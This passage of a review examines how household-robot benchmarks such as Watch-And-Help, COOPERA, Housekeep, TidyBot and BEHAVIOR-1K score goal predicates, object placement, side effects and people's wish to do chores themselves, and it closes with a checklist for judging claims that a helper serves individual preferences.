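| The person had been looking forward to setting the table | Wanting to do the task oneself | No |

A designer could close most of these gaps by adding predicates, but the final scene can't show what happened during the task or whether the person wanted help.

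### Why benchmarks use predicates anyway

A program can check predicates at every step, so nobody has to inspect the table after every run. Predicates also make goal inference measurable, because precision and recall require a list of right answers. People's tastes can still vary, but only in limited ways, such as the choice between wine glasses and water glasses in Puig and colleagues' work. A helper can learn that preference from one recording, which would be much harder if a goal could include anything a person might care about.

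The format can also express far more than Watch-And-Help's 30 predicates. In *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, people without special training wrote the goals in predicate logic. These goals can include conditions such as food being cooked or a cloth being folded. The researchers collected only one definition per activity, so although the benchmark draws on many people's views about which chores robots should do, it reflects only one view of what each finished chore looks like.

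*COOPERA* provides some evidence that predicate scores agree with human judgement. Its researchers scored the same assistance with predicates and by asking people whether each task the robot proposed fitted the simulated person's intention. The two scores differed by 0.085 to 0.120 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is fairly close, but the robot's own scores were only 0.34 to 0.51, and the check covered one episode per setting. Because the raters judged whether a task suited an intention such as setting the table, and not whether they would have liked the result, the agreement is not evidence about arrangement.

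### Arrangement, quality and where things belong

Before surveying people about what they want robots to do, Li and colleagues removed activities that their simulator or predicate language couldn't handle. One was setting up a nativity scene, which requires finer positioning than the predicates can describe. Another was sweetening food, which a robot can't judge by sight. Even a benchmark based on what people want can therefore leave out the chores that depend most on arrangement or taste.

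*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested finer preferences with simulated robot arms. It defined 37 preferences that leave the task's goal unchanged, such as putting a mug on the table with its handle facing outward, and included 312 tasks with and without them. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were in real life, averaging 8.35 out of 10.

The benchmark scores task success and preference satisfaction separately, so a robot that turns the handle the wrong way still completes the task but does worse on the preference. Current models, which turn images and instructions into movements, struggled to follow preferences without specific training. They could learn single preferences from demonstrations but had difficulty applying them to new tasks or handling conflicts between them. The robot receives each preference in words, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it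 could infer one from a person's behaviour.

Other studies examine where people want things kept. For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) had 372 people sort the furniture and surfaces in a room into right, wrong and implausible places for an object. The researchers collected ten answers for each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room. Agreement was mostly fair to moderate, even after they kept just the eight answers that agreed best. It was low for fruit, medicines and packaged food.

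In *Housekeep*, a place counts as correct if more than half of the annotators chose it. If six out of ten accept the counter for fruit and four accept the fridge, a robot that uses the fridge is marked wrong, even in the home of someone who keeps fruit there. A softer score gives the fridge 0.4, but this still describes an average household. The simulator also chooses the exact spot on a surface, so the benchmark doesn't test how well the robot arranges objects. Kant and colleagues' robot put 30% of familiar objects and 23% of unfamiliar ones in an accepted place. These figures depend on both how well it explored the house and how well it knew where things belong.

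*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) tested individual preferences instead. In each of 96 written scenarios, a language model received a few examples of where one person keeps things and had to decide where new objects should go.

| Information used | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The person's examples | 78.5% |
| The model's own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
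| A summary written by a human | 97.5% |

Random guessing would have put roughly 30% of objects in the right place, since each scenario had 3.5 possible places on average. Common sense therefore helped a little, but it wasn't enough to predict that a particular person keeps light clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. Summarizing the examples produced a rule like this. A real robot using this method put 85% of 240 objects in the right place.

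The model was a version of GPT-3, and current models would probably make better use of the examples. The researchers designed the scenarios to cover many ways of sorting things, so the gap between 45.6% and 91.2% doesn't measure how unusual real households are.

### Particular objects

In Watch-And-Help, any wine glass can satisfy a goal that calls for one, even a glass that a guest is using. A designer could require a particular glass by its number, but that preference would be hard to test because the helper works in a different apartment from the one in the recording, and the glass isn't there.

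Some navigation benchmarks include such preferences. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes one, Personalized Instance-based Navigation, in which an agent must find a user's own object among distractors. A household version could show the helper whose mug is whose before the chore begins and then put several similar mugs in the cupboard. The guest's glass would be harder, because it is off limits only while the guest is using it.

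### Manner and order

Eight of the preferences in *LIBERO-PeRM* are about how the robot moves, such as keeping the arm and the mug away from part of the table. Li and colleagues score these from the robot's path. Watch-And-Help could score some of the helper's behavior in a similar way, because the simulator has the state of the home at every step. For example, it could count how often the helper gets between the person and the stove, or check that the helper brings no plates until the person has wiped the table.

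It is harder to write a rule for when an interruption is welcome, so *InterSocialBench* (2026) collects people's judgements instead. Participants read about a situation at home and mark which of a companion robot's possible behaviours, such as offering comfort or staying quietly nearby, would be appropriate and which one is most important. The benchmark keeps each person's answers, including minority views that a majority rule would discard, and compares them with answers from seven language models. But choosing from a list doesn't show whether a robot would notice during a chore that someone is busy.

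### Side effects

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a home already reflects much of what its residents want, because they have been acting in it. Their algorithm infers what people care about from the current state of an environment. A row of clean glasses in a closed cupboard, for example, is unlikely unless someone wanted it that way. In small test environments, the algorithm could infer which side effects to avoid and how people wanted things organised.

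Puig and colleagues' NOPA uses a simpler rule, a penalty for needless changes, but this treats the home's starting state as ideal. Unless the helper infers that a dirty cup is part of the goal, it is penalized as much for moving the cup from the sofa to the dishwasher as for taking a clean glass from the cupboard and leaving it on the sofa.

If the penalty counts only relations between objects, as NOPA's goals do, it also leaves out the open cupboards, because "open" is a property of the cupboard itself.

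### Wishes that change

*COOPERA* lets a simulated person's wishes vary over several days, each divided into 12 one-hour periods. In one version, which the researchers call an open-ended variant of Watch-And-Help, every activity consists of three object placements. The robot sees the person do the first and has to work out the other two. At the end of the day, the person comments on the robot's help, and the researchers use these comments to retrain parts of its system. The scores in the table are based on F1.

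| Who the robot helped | Days with each person | Score on the final day |
|---|---|---|
| One person in one home | 5 | 0.51 |
| One person, in a different home each day | 5 | 0.47 |
| Three people in turn, in one home | 3 | 0.44 |
| Three people in turn, in three homes | 3 | 0.34 |

The robot had fewer days to get to know each of the three people, which may explain part of the difference. A separate test compared robots with and without earlier experience, and found that what a robot had learned about one person was less useful for helping another. Experience with the same person in other homes raised the score in a new home from 0.27 to 0.47, while experience with other people raised the score with a new person only from 0.26 to 0.34.

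The researchers also recorded what six real people intended to do over five days. The robot's scores with these plans were similar, from 0.32 to 0.50. But the simulated person chooses an intention at the start of each hour and then carries it out, so *COOPERA* doesn't test what happens when plans change partway through a task, for example when a guest cancels while someone is setting the table.

### Wanting to do the task oneself

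In the *BEHAVIOR-1K* survey, 1,461 people rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do various activities for them. Each of the 2,090 activities received 50 ratings. The average rating was 5.16, but individual respondents' averages ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Someone near the bottom of that range might not want most of the help that these benchmarks reward. Li and colleagues then built the benchmark mainly from the highest-rated activities, which left out many chores that people would rather do themselves.

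*Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings with US surveys of how people spend their time and how they feel during each activity. The desire for a robot was almost unrelated to the time people spend on an activity (a rank correlation of 0.03), but it was stronger for activities they enjoy less (−0.36) or find more painful (0.30). People spend more time preparing food and drink than on any other household activity, yet it is the one they least want to automate. They are much keener to have a robot clean the kitchen afterwards.

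Speedup, which measures time saved, may therefore be a poor guide to what help people want. But these correlations are moderate and compare averages from different groups of people, so they can't predict what one person would choose. The survey also asked about a robot doing a whole activity, and someone who loves cooking may still be glad of help with part of it, such as fetching the onions.

A more direct approach is to ask people what they want to keep for themselves. *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023) asked interviewees whether there were any tasks they would not want a robot to help with. Researchers could ask this before a trial and include some of those tasks. The best helper would do nothing on them. Smart Help's penalty for unnecessary help doesn't cover this case, because it depends on what the main agent can do, regardless of what it enjoys.

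### What ratings and questions can add

Human ratings can capture things nobody thought to write as a predicate, but only if people judge the result by their own standards, which participants with assigned goals can't do. Wu and colleagues had 40 people make 960 comparisons between two sets of object placements. The raters judged which set better matched a list of written examples, so they were also applying someone else's standards. They preferred the summary method in 46.9% of comparisons and the best alternative in 19.1%, and had no preference in the rest.

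Letting people rate their own tables would reveal badly placed plates and unwelcome interruptions. But people may notice some problems only later, such as a knife in the wrong drawer, so researchers should ask them again the next day.

A helper could also ask about preferences, but it would need to recognise what it doesn't know. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested this on phones, with 130 tasks that leave out some details. An agent can find some of these details in the user's activity history but has to ask for others. Seven leading agents were better at carrying out the required actions than at doing what the user wanted, especially when they could learn the preference only by asking. Their main weakness was failing to recognise when they needed to ask. A household helper can also learn by watching the person, but it risks interrupting them.

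### A checklist for claims about preferences

A high score is evidence that a helper serves someone's preferences only if ignoring those preferences would have lowered the score. The following questions help to check this:

1. Who chose the goal? If the designers drew it at random, a high score shows only that the helper can serve an assigned goal.
2. Do results that the person would rank differently get different scores? Researchers can show people pairs of final scenes with equal scores and count how often they clearly prefer one.
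3. How well would a helper do if it treated everyone the same? If it scores almost as high as the helper under test, the result is weak evidence of adapting to individuals.
4. How did the helper learn the preference? One that follows written preferences may be unable to infer them from behaviour or to recognise when it should ask.
5. Do the researchers report task success and preference satisfaction separately? An average could hide a helper that finishes every chore but ignores how the person wants it done.
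6. Does the score cover what happened before the final scene, including interruptions and the order of the work?
7. Did anyone check the rest of the home, including open doors and objects that weren't part of the goal?
8. Could the person change their mind during the chore, and did the researchers then score the helper on the new goal?
9. Did the test include people who wanted to do the chore themselves, and did the helper get full marks for leaving it to them?
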